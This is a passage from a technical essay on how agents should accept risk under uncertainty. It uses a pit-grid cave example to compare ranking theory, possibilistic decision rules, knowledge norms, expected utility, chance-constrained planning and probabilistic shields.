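- Worlds B, C and D: $(\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2)/3$ each
- World E: $2\varepsilon^2$

These add up to one, and the hazard probability of [1,3] is $\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon + \tfrac{4}{3}\varepsilon^2$. The agent computes average costs as expressions of this kind and compares two of them by checking which is larger for every sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. Bonet and Pearl prove that value iteration, a standard algorithm, then finds the best policy that depends only on the current state (or the current ranking, if the agent can't see the state), if later costs count for less than earlier ones. When every possible outcome has rank 0, the rankings become plain sets of states.

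With the usual scores, entering [1,3] is worth about $1000 - 1333\varepsilon$ and leaving is worth 0, so the agent enters. It would also enter for a single point, since any ordinary number is larger than a multiple of $\varepsilon$. To make death count for more, a designer can give it a score such as $-1000/\varepsilon$. Entering is then worth about 1000 − 667 = 333, and the agent still enters. But if pits are independent and each has probability $\varepsilon$, the hazard probability of [1,3] is about $2\varepsilon$ instead of $\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon$. Entering is then worth about 1000 − 2000 = −1000, and the agent should leave. Bonet and Pearl note that many probability distributions fit the same ranking. In a close case like this one, the agent's choice depends on which distribution the designer picks.

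### Small risks that add up

Suppose the agent meets the same stuck position in fifty separate caves, each time with a hazard probability of 0.02, and enters [1,3] every time. Its chance of dying in at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The rank of dying in at least one cave is the minimum of fifty ranks of 1, which is 1. The agent therefore believes it will survive all fifty, although it will probably die. Its chance of survival falls below one half by the 35th cave, or by the second if the hazard probability is 0.31.

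This follows from what Spohn set out to model. Someone who believes each of two things normally believes both together, so an agent that believes it will survive each cave should believe it will survive them all. This can fail if belief is defined as having a probability above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent believes it will survive any one cave, which has a probability of 0.98, but not that it will survive all fifty, which has a probability of 0.36.

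Ranking can also place the more dangerous of two routes first. Suppose one route has a single step of rank 1, with a risk of 0.02, and another has a thousand steps of rank 2, each with a risk of 0.02², or 0.0004. The second route has the better rank, but the agent's probability of dying on it is 0.33, about sixteen times that of the first.

Bonet and Pearl's expressions partly fix this. Fifty risks of $2\varepsilon$ add up to about $100\varepsilon$, so the agent can tell that fifty caves are worse than one. But it still treats $100\varepsilon$ as smaller than any ordinary number, and if $\varepsilon$ is really 0.01, then $100\varepsilon$ is 1. Ranks are a reasonable guide when the number of risky steps times the risk of each is well below one. To check that, the agent needs at least a rough estimate of the risk, which a ranking doesn't provide.

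### What order alone can decide

Bonet and Pearl measure both likelihoods and costs in powers of $\varepsilon$. An agent with less information may have only a ranking of worlds by plausibility and a ranking of outcomes by preference, with no way to compare an item in one with an item in the other. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, examined the rule that seems most natural for such an agent, which is to prefer one action to another if it is more likely to give the better of their two outcomes than the worse.

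If the likelihoods are ordinary probabilities, the rule can rank actions in a circle. Fargier and Perny (2013) give an example in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*. Restated with the outcomes of the cave, it has three equally probable worlds. One action leads to gold, an empty-handed exit and death in the three worlds respectively. Another leads to exit, death and gold, and a third to death, gold and exit. The first beats the second in two worlds out of three, the second beats the third in two, and the third beats the first in two.

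Dubois and colleagues ruled out circular preferences by requiring strict preferences to be transitive, so an agent that prefers $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$ must prefer $f$ to $h$. They also kept several of Savage's axioms for rational choice. One is the sure-thing principle, under which worlds where two actions have the same outcome do not affect which action is better. Another is that the agent's preferences between outcomes do not depend on which world it is in. Finally, there must be at least three outcomes, no two of which are equally good.

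These modest requirements have a drastic consequence. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be events that can't happen together, with $X$ likelier than $Y$ and also likelier than $Z$, and consider three actions:

| Action | If $X$ | If $Y$ | If $Z$ | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | gold | exit | exit | exit |
| $g$ | exit | gold | exit | exit |
| $h$ | death | gold | gold | exit |

1. $f$ does better than $g$ if $X$ happens and worse if $Y$ happens. Since $X$ is likelier, the agent prefers $f$.
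2. $g$ does better than $h$ if $X$ happens and worse if $Z$ happens, so the agent prefers $g$.
3. By transitivity it prefers $f$ to $h$. But $f$ does better than $h$ only if $X$ happens, and worse if either $Y$ or $Z$ does. So $X$ must be likelier than $Y$ and $Z$ put together.

Repeating the argument shows that a world more likely than each of the others is also more likely than all of them combined. Ranks and possibility measures have this property, but probabilities in general do not. In the pit grid with $p = 0.3$, world A is the most probable at 0.40, but the other four worlds have a combined probability of 0.60.

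Fargier and Perny show that the trouble affects a whole class of rules. Under these rules, the choice between two actions depends only on which does better in each world, not on how much better it does or what other actions are available. If strict preference is also transitive, and there are three distinct outcomes with stable preferences over them, then there is exactly one predominant group of worlds. The agent prefers an action that does better throughout that group, whatever happens in the other worlds. If each action does better in some of the group's worlds, the agent has no strict preference. Requiring only that strict preferences not form a cycle doesn't help much, because some world still has an absolute veto.

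With the ranks above, the predominant group in the pit grid is world A alone. In A, entering [1,3] leads to the gold, so the agent enters no matter how bad death is or how little the gold is worth, which makes the rule very risky. If all five worlds are equally plausible, they all belong to the group. Entering [1,3] is better than leaving in A and C but worse in B, D and E, so the agent can't choose.

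Dubois and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example of Savage's. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a cup first, or throw it away. An agent that follows the rule breaks the egg into the bowl if it thinks the egg is probably fresh and throws it away if it thinks the egg is probably rotten. If it has no opinion, it may choose any of the three actions. It never has a reason to prefer the cup, since in each state one of the other two actions is better. Dubois and colleagues predict that following the rule would lead to "many starving days, and garbage cans with lots of spoiled fresh eggs".

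### One scale for likelihood and preference

The cup becomes a sensible choice if the agent can compare how unlikely a world is with how good an outcome is. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, put both on a single ordered scale from 0 to 1. If $\pi(w)$ is the possibility of world $w$ and $\mu(a,w)$ is the level of the outcome of action $a$ there, their pessimistic rule scores each action by

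$$u(a) = \min_{w} \max\{\,1-\pi(w),\; \mu(a,w)\,\}$$

A bad outcome lowers the score only to the extent that its world is plausible. If all the worlds are fully plausible, the rule is maximin. The cook with no opinion about the egg uses the cup, because the worst outcome of doing so, a five-egg omelette and a cup to wash, is better than the worst outcome of either alternative.

In the pit grid, let world A have possibility 1, let B, C and D have 0.5, and let E have 0.2. Let gold have level 1 and death level 0. Entering [2,2] scores 0 because the agent would die in a fully plausible world. Entering [1,3] or [3,1] scores 0.5 because the most plausible worlds where the agent would die have possibility 0.5. Leaving scores the level the agent assigns to exiting empty-handed. If that level is 0.3, the agent enters [1,3], and if it is 0.7, the agent leaves. Both levels fit the same two lists, one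 ranking the exit between gold and death and the other ranking A as the most plausible world. Fargier and Perny use a similar reversal to show that the common scale contains information the lists don't, and that someone has to get it by questioning the decision-maker.

The rule violates the sure-thing principle. If two actions could both plausibly end in the same disaster, both score 0, and the agent is indifferent between them even if one does better in every other world. The rule also doesn't average over outcomes, so no prize is large enough to make up for a risk. In the example, entering [1,3] would still score 0.5 even if the gold were worth a billion points.

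Sabbadin (2013) extended the pessimistic rule to POMDPs. A possibilistic belief assigns each state a level from a finite scale, so the number of possible beliefs is finite, unlike with probabilities, but it can still grow exponentially with the number of states. In his example, a robot tries to reach the corner of a small room without knowing where it starts, and it can sense only the walls around its square. Eight beliefs describe everything it may come to know, and the algorithm settles on a policy after four rounds.

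That policy scores 0.8 from every start except the corner, because a slip has possibility 0.2. The score is the same whether the corner is one move away or several, because a path's possibility is that of its least possible step. The common scale therefore avoids the reckless choices made under the purely ordinal rule, but it still doesn't add up small risks.

Another way to do without numbers is to draw only conclusions that hold for every probability distribution that fits what the agent knows. Wellman (2013), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, records only the direction in which one thing influences another, for example that a treatment makes a cure more likely. In his example, a doctor who can test for a disease, treat it, or do both has eight strategies, including absurd ones such as testing and then ignoring the result. The directions alone rule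 out all but three: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat only if the result is positive. Choosing among these three means weighing the treatment's side effects against the chance of disease, and Wellman acknowledges that directions can't settle such trade-offs. The choice between entering [1,3] and going home is a trade-off of the same kind.

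## How much risk an agent may accept

Using probabilities, the stuck agent can calculate that entering [1,3] has a 31% chance of being fatal if $p = 0.2$, and a 2% chance if $p = 0.01$. It still needs a rule for deciding whether 31% or 2% is too much. Some philosophers would let the agent act as if the square is safe only if it knows that the square is safe. Decision theorists would weigh the chance of death against the value of surviving. Many engineers instead set the highest risk they will accept and look for the best plan within that limit.

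### Acting only on what one knows

Hawthorne and Stanley argue in *Knowledge and Action* that you should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if you know it. They call this the Action-Knowledge Principle. Their argument starts from how people criticise one another.

1. We blame people who act without knowledge even when nothing goes wrong. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe is negligent. He can't excuse himself by pointing out that the needle turned out to be clean, or that he was very confident.
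2. A justified belief isn't always enough. Suppose you hold one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 prize, and someone offers you a cent for it. It would be absurd to reason that you will lose, that the ticket is therefore worth nothing and that you should take the cent. Yet you have excellent grounds for thinking that you will lose.
3. Neither the doctor nor the ticket holder knows the thing he is relying on, and this is the most natural explanation of what they do wrong. So the norm for action is knowledge.

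Hawthorne and Stanley expect many epistemologists to resist step 2, because they think a justified belief is enough. The needle case doesn't show that this view is wrong, since the doctor's confidence may have been unjustified. The lottery case is better, but it has another explanation. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so a cent is a bad price whatever the seller knows.

The principle concerns the reason for an action, which can be bad even when the action is right. Hawthorne and Stanley describe a doctor who performs an operation that is worth the risk, but whose reason is that the patient will not die. An agent that enters [1,3] because a ranking of worlds makes the square "safe by default" is in the same position. If pits are rare, entering may be right, but the agent doesn't know that the square is clear. It can use "there is no pit here" as a reason only when a square is provably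 safe.

The obvious objection is that such a rule forbids almost everything, since nobody who sets out in a car knows they will arrive unhurt. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that people may also act on chances, if they know what those chances are. A driver at a fork can turn left because the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, if she knows that three of the five people she asked pointed that way. This is different from acting on the belief that the restaurant is on the left. In another of their examples, someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella on a walk, while someone who thinks it will rain cancels the walk.

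The reply preserves the principle, but the principle no longer limits risk, because an agent can know that a square's hazard probability is 0.31 just as well as it can know that it is 0.02. Hawthorne and Stanley use expected utility to decide whether to act.

They do say that whatever you know should have probability 1 in that calculation. This leads to a second objection, that you should then bet on anything you know at any odds, even if ten children would die if you were wrong. They reply that knowledge depends on the stakes, so you stop knowing something when they are too high. They concede that this doesn't help with small bets at extreme odds, such as three dollars against a millionth of a millionth of a penny. They also reply that someone who accepts such a bet may act correctly but show a bad disposition, because the same person would accept it in similar cases where they only seemed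 to know. An agent in the pit grid always stakes its life, so the first reply makes what it knows depend on how much danger it can tolerate, which the rule was supposed to settle.

### Knowing a probability

It isn't obvious that one can know a probability. In any given world, [1,3] either has a pit or doesn't, and some philosophers deny that "there is probably a pit" describes a fact about the world. *Mighty Knowledge*, by Beddor and Goldstein, discusses the philosopher Sarah Moss's view that such probabilistic claims can still be known. On her view, a probabilistic belief must meet the same conditions as other knowledge, for example that it couldn't easily have been false.

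In Moss's example, Alice takes part in a psychology study and receives a letter telling her that she probably finds her friend Bert attractive. The letter is correct, but disgruntled lab assistants have sent nearly every participant a fake letter with the same message. Alice's belief is justified, but it is right only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Similarly, suppose that most guidebooks to the cave contain invented figures for the frequency of pits, and the agent happens to own one with a real figure, 0.2. If the agent correctly calculates that [1,3] has a hazard probability of 0.31, then on Moss's view it doesn't know this.

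Beddor and Goldstein think Moss is on the right track but hasn't explained what it means for a belief about a probability to be false. They propose that each world has a body of information, and that a belief counts as knowledge only if it matches that information in every nearby world where the agent holds it.

They reject a simpler account, on which an agent knows that there might be a pit whenever its knowledge doesn't rule one out, because it implies that agents know everything they believe. Suppose an agent believes that [1,3] is clear but doesn't know it. On the simpler account, it knows, and therefore believes, that there might be a pit there. But an agent that believes this doesn't believe that the square is clear, which contradicts the supposition.

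The useful part of Moss's view for a designer is its requirement on where a probability comes from. Two agents may both use 0.31, one because it has sampled many caves and the other because it guessed $p$ and happened to be right. A rule based only on the number treats them alike.

### The break-even risk

Expected utility theory gives the agent a definite answer. Let $h$ be the hazard probability of a step, and let $V$ be the value in points of going on alive after taking it. Death still scores −1000 and leaving scores 0. The step is worth $(1-h)V - 1000h$ on average, which is above zero if

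$$h < \frac{V}{V+1000} \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad V > 1000\,\frac{h}{1-h}$$

The break-even risk is $V/(V+1000)$. By the formulas for $h$ derived earlier, entering [1,3] is worthwhile only if $V$ exceeds $1000\,p(2-p)/(1-p)$, and entering [2,2] only if $V$ exceeds $1000/(p(1-p))$.

| Prior $p$ | $V$ needed to enter [1,3] | $V$ needed to enter [2,2] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 101,000 |
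| 0.2 | 450 | 6,250 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 4,000 |

The gold is worth 1000 points, so entering [2,2] is never worth the risk. Whether entering [1,3] is worth the risk depends on the true value of $V$. The earlier figure of 1000 for $V$ assumed that a survivor always finds the gold.

We can estimate $V$ better by following the agent beyond [1,3]. Suppose the gold is equally likely to be in any of the 13 unvisited squares, and that after entering [1,3] the agent enters only provably safe squares and then goes home. If it feels no breeze in [1,3], then [1,4] and [2,3] are provably safe. If it also feels none in [1,4], then [2,4] is provably safe, and so on round the cave. With $p = 0.2$, the agent searches about 4.5 of the 13 squares on average, counting [1,3]. It finds the gold about 34% of the time, and $V$ is about 343 points before the cost of steps. That is less than 450, so it should go home.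 With $p = 0.01$, it searches about 11.4 squares, $V$ is about 873, and it should enter. An agent willing to take more risks later would have a somewhat higher $V$, so the choice at $p = 0.2$ is close.

Refusing to weigh harms against gains is hard to defend. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* describes an agent whose goal is to minimise the probability of being injured in a car accident. Such an agent would never get into a car, walk along a pavement or visit the ground floor of a building. The chapter adds that plans can fail in many ways, some much worse than others, a difference that the probability of success alone does not capture.

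The trouble with expected utility is that a large enough prize justifies any risk short of certainty. If $V$ were a billion, the break-even risk would be 0.999999 and the agent should step into [2,2]. The designer must also assign a utility to death, and small changes in that number can change the decision near the break-even point. If the designer had set it at −500 instead of −1000, an agent with $p = 0.2$ would need $V$ to exceed only 225, so it should enter.

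### Looking first

The agent's choice so far has been to step or to leave. Suppose it can also pay to shine a torch into [1,3] before deciding. If it sees a pit there, the hazard probability of each of the other two squares is $1/(2-p)$, which is above one half, so it should go home. If the square is clear, it enters safely. Before paying for the torch, its expected score is therefore $(1-h)V$. Without the torch, the agent scores either 0 or $(1-h)V - 1000h$, whichever is higher. The difference is what the torch is worth:

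$$\text{value of looking} = \min\{\,(1-h)V,\; 1000h\,\}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $V = 343$, an agent without a torch would go home, and looking is worth 237 points. With $p = 0.01$ and $V = 873$, it would enter, and looking is worth only 20. For a given $V$, looking is worth most when $h$ equals the break-even risk, where the agent is indifferent between entering and going home. Looking is worth nothing to an agent that would do the same thing whatever it saw.

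Gathering information can be worthwhile even when it does harm. *Planning with Uncertainty* gives the example of medical tests, which sometimes hurt patients but make later treatment possible. The same reasoning applies to the agent's step into [2,1] at the start of the walk, which lowers its score by a point or two but lets it learn about [2,2] and [3,1].

### A limit instead of a price

In many applications, nobody can justify a particular penalty for failure. The pit grid's −1000 comes from a textbook, but spacecraft designers have no such source. Khonji and Khalifa (2023) point to earlier work in which planners that treated violations as negative rewards took either far too much risk or far too little. They add that adjusting the rewards by hand burdens the designer, who can't test every scenario.

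Goldman and Boddy (1994), in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, suggested that the user name a small number ε and that the planner look for a plan that reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. They accepted that weighing outcomes by their utilities is "in an ideal sense, the Right Thing", but noted that no one could translate a planner's goals into utilities without human help, and that engineers of risky systems usually specify a maximum failure rate over some period of use.

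In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) call penalties for failure "arbitrary" and report that the people responsible for a space mission usually want an explicit limit on risk. For example, the operators of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity checked the probability of a safe landing against a threshold before deciding whether to correct the spacecraft's course. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

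Goldman and Boddy's planner builds a tree of actions and their possible outcomes, and adds up the probabilities of the branches that reach the goal. It works next on the unfinished branch with the highest probability, and can stop as soon as the total reaches 1 − ε. The limit ε reduces the planner's work as well as defining acceptable risk, because a planner that required certainty would have to find a way to the goal from every outcome, however unlikely.

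A risk limit still implies a penalty for death, although nobody has to state it. With a limit of 0.3 and $p = 0.2$, the agent may not enter [1,3], where the risk is 0.31. If $V$ is 1000, refusing makes sense only if death is worse than about −2,200, and if $V$ is a million, only if it is worse than about −2.2 million. Below the limit, the implied penalty can fall to zero. With $p = 0.01$ and a limit of 0.05, an agent that only maximises its gold would run a 2% risk of death for a single point. It would also pay nothing for the torch, because the torch would only prevent deaths that don't count in its score. A designer can avoid this by keeping a penalty for death as well as the limit, but then has to choose the size of the penalty.

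Ono and colleagues calculate the penalty from a limit on total risk. Their method adds a penalty λ to the objective function each time the spacecraft enters a forbidden state, finds the plan that minimizes the sum, and adjusts λ until the plan's total risk meets the limit. The calculation is the same as with a penalty chosen by hand, but the mission's managers only have to choose the risk limit, which is a quantity they understand.

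### Two roads and one blizzard

To check a plan against a limit, the planner has to combine the risks of its steps correctly. Goldman and Boddy's example is a skier who can drive to either of two resorts, Snowbird or Park City. There is a blizzard with probability 0.1. In a blizzard, each road is open with probability 0.1, and otherwise with probability 0.999. The chance that the road to Snowbird is open is

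$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.999 = 0.9091$$

so it is closed 9.1% of the time, and so is the other road. If the roads were independent, both would be closed with probability 0.0909² ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%. A skier who accepted a 5% chance of failure would be satisfied with a plan to try one and then the other.

But the same blizzard closes both roads. Given the weather, the roads really are independent, so the planner should multiply their probabilities separately for each kind of weather and then average:

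$$P(\text{both closed}) = 0.1 \times 0.9^2 + 0.9 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.081$$

The plan fails 8.1% of the time, which is ten times the rate in the first calculation and exceeds the 5% limit. The second road adds less than one percentage point to the chance of skiing, because once the skier finds the first road closed, the probability of a blizzard has risen to 0.99 and the probability that the second road is open is only 0.11.

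Goldman and Boddy suggest flying to Switzerland instead, or listening to the radio first and flying only if it reports a blizzard. How much the radio helps depends on when the skier must commit. If a flight is still available after the drive, the forecast only saves the skier a wasted drive. If the last flight leaves before the skier could check the road, listening first raises the chance of skiing from 92% to almost 100%, assuming that flights always get through and the forecast is always right. The planner also has to keep track of what the agent has heard. Goldman and Boddy warn that without a rule for this, it could produce a plan to ignore a bad forecast and keep listening until a better one comes.

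Assuming independence can also make a plan look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the agent in the pit grid, with $p = 0.2$, plans to enter [1,3] and then [3,1]. Each square has a 0.31 probability of containing a pit, so the agent's chance of dying would be 0.52 if the two pits were independent. The true chance is 0.45, because the probability of a pit in [3,1] falls to 0.2 once the agent has survived [1,3].

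### Constrained and chance-constrained planning

Researchers now usually write a limit into an MDP or POMDP. In a constrained POMDP, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. In a chance-constrained POMDP, the designer marks some states as failures, and the risk limit Δ applies to the probability of ever reaching one:

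$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \text{reward}_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\pi(\text{the run reaches a failure}) \le \Delta$$

The two definitions can coincide. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that if, for example, a failure that ends the run has a cost of 1, the expected total cost equals the probability of failure. It lists limits of this kind on bankruptcy, blackouts and medical emergencies.

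A limit on expected damage and a limit on the probability of exceeding a given amount differ when damage builds up or varies in size. If a rover suffers damage of 10 in half of its runs and none in the others, its expected damage is 5, so it meets an expected-cost limit of 5. It would not meet a rule that damage may exceed 5 in at most one run in ten. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies rules of the second kind, which set a budget for the total cost and a maximum probability of exceeding it. To follow such a rule, an agent may need to remember more than its current state, such as how much damage it has already suffered.

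A chance constraint does not account for how bad a failure is. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) instead uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. Suppose one step has a 2% chance of breaking a wheel, at a cost of 50, and another has a 2% chance of destroying the rover, at a cost of 1000. Both meet a 5% limit on the chance of failure, but the average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes is 20 for the first step and 400 for the second. The method leaves the rest of the planner unchanged, but the designer again has to assign a numerical cost to the harm.

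Finding the best policy within a risk limit is hard when the agent can't see its state. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) gives a search algorithm that uses optimistic estimates of risk to discard plans that are certain to exceed the limit. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) points out that the algorithm also uses these estimates for every part of the plan that the search has not yet reached, so if the user stops the search early, the plan's real risk can be much higher than the algorithm reports.

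*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from the agent's belief, and uses it to guide a search through possible futures. In one test, the agent moves along a line and has to stop at the origin, but it can sense its position well only near a light ten steps away. With the probability of failure limited to 1%, it failed in 1% of 100 runs. In a test on underground storage of carbon dioxide, where any leak counted as a failure and the limit was 5%, it failed in 5% of runs. For the first test, Moss and colleagues also tried a planner that used penalties, with values from −10 to −1000, but none gave as good a combination of safety and reward.

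These results show that a designer can ask for a failure rate and get roughly that rate, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. Even if the true rate were 3%, 100 runs would produce at most one failure about a fifth of the time. The method also raises its internal threshold when the search finds too few actions that meet the limit. This adjustment was necessary, since the agent failed in 66% of the runs on the line with a fixed threshold, but it makes the limit only a target. The formula that combines the risk of the next step with the risk of later steps also assumes that these risks are independent, as the mistaken calculation about the two roads did.

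Keeping to a risk limit lowers an agent's reward, but better information can make up for the loss. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) tested an agent with noisy sensors in a small grid, with an expected-cost limit of 0.69. The agent earned a reward of about 3.4 within the limit. Without the limit, it earned 3.9 but incurred a cost of 1.3. An agent that could see exactly where it was earned 4.2 while still meeting the limit, so in this grid, knowing the agent's position raised the reward more than removing the limit did.

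An agent that can react to what it finds also has an easier problem than one that must commit in advance. *How Lucky Are You to Know Your Way?* (Castro, D'Argenio and Fervari) defines "knowing how" to reach a goal with a probability of at least $q$. In their example, someone leaves a burning building and then has to raise the alarm. Half the time there is a panic button, which always works, and half the time there is only a mobile phone, which works 90% of the time. A plan fixed in advance succeeds with probability 0.5 if it relies on the button and 0.45 if it relies on the phone. Someone who uses whichever is there succeeds with probability 0.95. Castro and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a fixed sequence of actions reaches the goal with probability at least $q$. If the agent can switch between its available plans along the way, the question can be decided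 in polynomial time.

### Limits that hold only at the start

All these limits apply to the risk of the whole run, as assessed at its start. With a limit of 0.1 and $p = 0.2$, the agent in the stuck position may not simply enter [1,3], because its risk would be 0.31. But it could choose at random, entering with probability 0.32 and otherwise going home, because its risk before the draw is 0.32 × 0.31 ≈ 0.1. If the draw selects entering, the agent enters even though its risk is then 0.31.

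*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same thing can happen without deliberate randomness. A rover can drive through tunnel A, which is more rewarding but has a 0.5 probability of being rocky, or through tunnel B, which has no rocks. Rocks cause damage of 10, and the limit on expected damage is 5. A sensor that is right 80% of the time first checks tunnel A. The expected damage in A is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one. The two readings are equally likely, so the average is 5, and the best policy within the limit is to drive through A whatever the sensor reports.

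In half of its runs, the rover therefore drives into a tunnel where it expects to break the limit, although the safe one is still open. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". If the rover replanned after the bad reading with the same limit, it would choose tunnel B. The new policy would differ from the original even though nothing unforeseen had happened.

*Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) works out how far an agent's beliefs can stray from such a limit. In its example, Alice and Bob should fire at the same time, and when Alice fires, Bob must fire too with a probability of at least 0.95. Alice sends Bob two messages, each of which is lost with probability 0.1, and then fires regardless. Bob fires if he receives at least one, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.99. But Bob also sends a reply, and if Alice receives his "No", she fires while certain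 that he won't.

Zamir and Moses proved that an agent's average degree of belief in success, over the occasions when it acts, equals the probability of success. The theorem requires that, given what the agent has observed, its decision to act is independent of whether it will succeed. If the probability of success is 0.99, the agent's average doubt is 0.01, so its doubt can exceed 0.1 on at most a tenth of those occasions. In general, a success rate of $1-\varepsilon^2$ means that the agent is at least $1-\varepsilon$ sure on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the occasions when it acts. An agent that must never fail has to know, whenever it acts, that the condition for success holds. So for an agent that accepts no risk, something close to Hawthorne and Stanley's principle follows from the task, without appeal to blame.

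The average may also be taken over different tasks. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) presents a planner for robots whose exact behaviour is unknown, and its guarantee holds on average over planning problems drawn from the same source. An average failure rate of 5% could then mean no failures in nine rooms out of ten and a 50% failure rate in the tenth.

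Ho and colleagues fix this by applying the limit to every belief the agent can reach, counting the damage so far and the damage still expected. The rover then has to take tunnel B after a bad reading. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, let each state have its own limit on future costs, which applies however the agent got there. A robot that enters a crowd, for example, must keep its risk of collision low from then on, even if it has avoided collisions so far.

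Such a rule can require the agent to remember its past. Suppose that two rooms lead to the same third room, where an action earns one point and incurs a cost of 1. Agents that start in the first room may incur no cost, and agents that start in the second may incur 1. A policy based only on the current room has to forgo the point every time, while one that also uses the starting room can earn it in half of the runs. Gan and Mandal proved that finding even an approximately best policy without memory is NP-hard. With memory, a computer can find a nearly best policy in polynomial time, and the agent has to store only the reward and the cost that it is still aiming for, not its whole history.

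## Enforcing a risk limit one step at a time

A planner that works out a whole policy in advance can also compute the policy's risk. Often no such policy is available to check, because the agent is still learning or because its choices come from a neural network that can't be read as a plan. A shield doesn't need the policy, because it checks each action when the agent proposes it. Checking actions one at a time has no drawback when the risk limit is zero, but it usually does when the limit is higher.

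### Why zero is special

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) ask that a shield be both safe and permissive. It is safe if the risk of the whole run stays within the limit whatever the agent proposes, and permissive if it never interferes with an agent whose policy already meets the limit.

When the risk limit is zero, the classical shield has both properties. It is safe because it keeps an agent that starts in the winning region inside that region.

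The shield is also permissive. Suppose it blocks an action that the agent's policy would sometimes take. That action may lead out of the region, to a state where even the safest policy has some risk. Since the policy has a probability above zero of reaching that state, its total risk is also above zero, so it didn't meet the limit in the first place.

### The impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between zero and one, there is an MDP in which no shield is both safe and permissive. In their example, the limit is 0.5 and the agent enters a left or right room with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and one that certainly leads to a hazard.

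| Choice in the left room | Choice in the right room | Risk of the run | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| harmful | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | harmful | 0.5 | yes |
| harmful | harmful | 1 | no |

1. A safe shield must interfere with an agent that would choose the harmful action in both rooms. It has to do so in at least one room, say the left.
2. When it interferes, the shield has the following information: chance led to the left room, and the agent proposes the harmful action.
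3. An agent that would choose the safe action in the right room produces exactly the same information. The shield must treat the two agents alike, so it interferes with this one as well.
4. But this agent's policy has a risk of 0.5, which is within the limit. So the shield isn't permissive.

If the shield interferes in the right room instead, the same argument applies with the rooms swapped. Remembering the whole run doesn't help, because the missing information is about a room the agent never entered.

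The proof works for other limits if the run can also end before the agent reaches either room. For a limit of 0.1, the run could go straight to a hazard with probability 0.05, to each room with probability 0.05, and otherwise to safety. One harmful choice then brings the risk to 0.1, and two bring it to 0.15.

Heck and colleagues trace the difficulty to a general property of shields. A shield that allows two policies must also allow any mixture that acts like one or the other in each situation. Mixing two zero-risk policies gives another zero-risk policy, because each run of the mixture is one that a zero-risk policy could have produced. Mixing the policies in the two middle rows of the table can give the policy in the last row.

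The pit grid has the same structure if the designer limits the risk of the whole run. With $p = 0.2$, an agent that has felt no breeze in [1,1] will feel breezes in both [1,2] and [2,1] with probability 0.232. Entering [1,3] in that situation is fatal with probability 0.31, which adds 0.232 × 0.31 = 0.072 to the risk of the run as assessed at the start. With a limit of 0.1, entering is acceptable if the agent would take a total risk of at most 0.028 in all the other situations where it might get stuck, but someone watching the agent in this cave can't tell whether it would.

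### Shields that compare each action with the safest one

Researchers had been building shields for positive limits long before the theorem. In the best-known design, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let $r(a)$ be the risk if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. With a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the δ-shield allows $a$ if

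$$\delta \cdot r(a) \le \min_{a'} r(a')$$

The shield allows only the safest actions when $\delta = 1$, actions with up to twice the lowest risk when $\delta = 0.5$, and every action when $\delta = 0$. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because every action is dangerous in some states, where an absolute threshold might leave the agent with no allowed action. In simulations of Pac-Man and warehouse robots, shielded agents violated the safety rules less often than unshielded ones and also performed better.

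The rule nevertheless guarantees no particular level of risk. In an example by Heck and colleagues, an agent makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 0.1 risk. Each choice is between a harmless action and a risky one that leads to a hazard with probability 0.1. An agent that takes no risky action has a risk of 0.1, an agent that takes one has 0.19, and an agent that takes both has

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

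Suppose the limit is 0.1 and $\delta = 0.5$. At the first choice, the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and the risky one 0.19. This is less than twice as much, so the shield allows the risky action. If the agent survives, the numbers at the second choice are the same, and the shield allows the risky action again. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of nearly three times the limit. With twenty such choices, the shield would allow every risky action, and an agent that took them all would have a total risk of 0.89.

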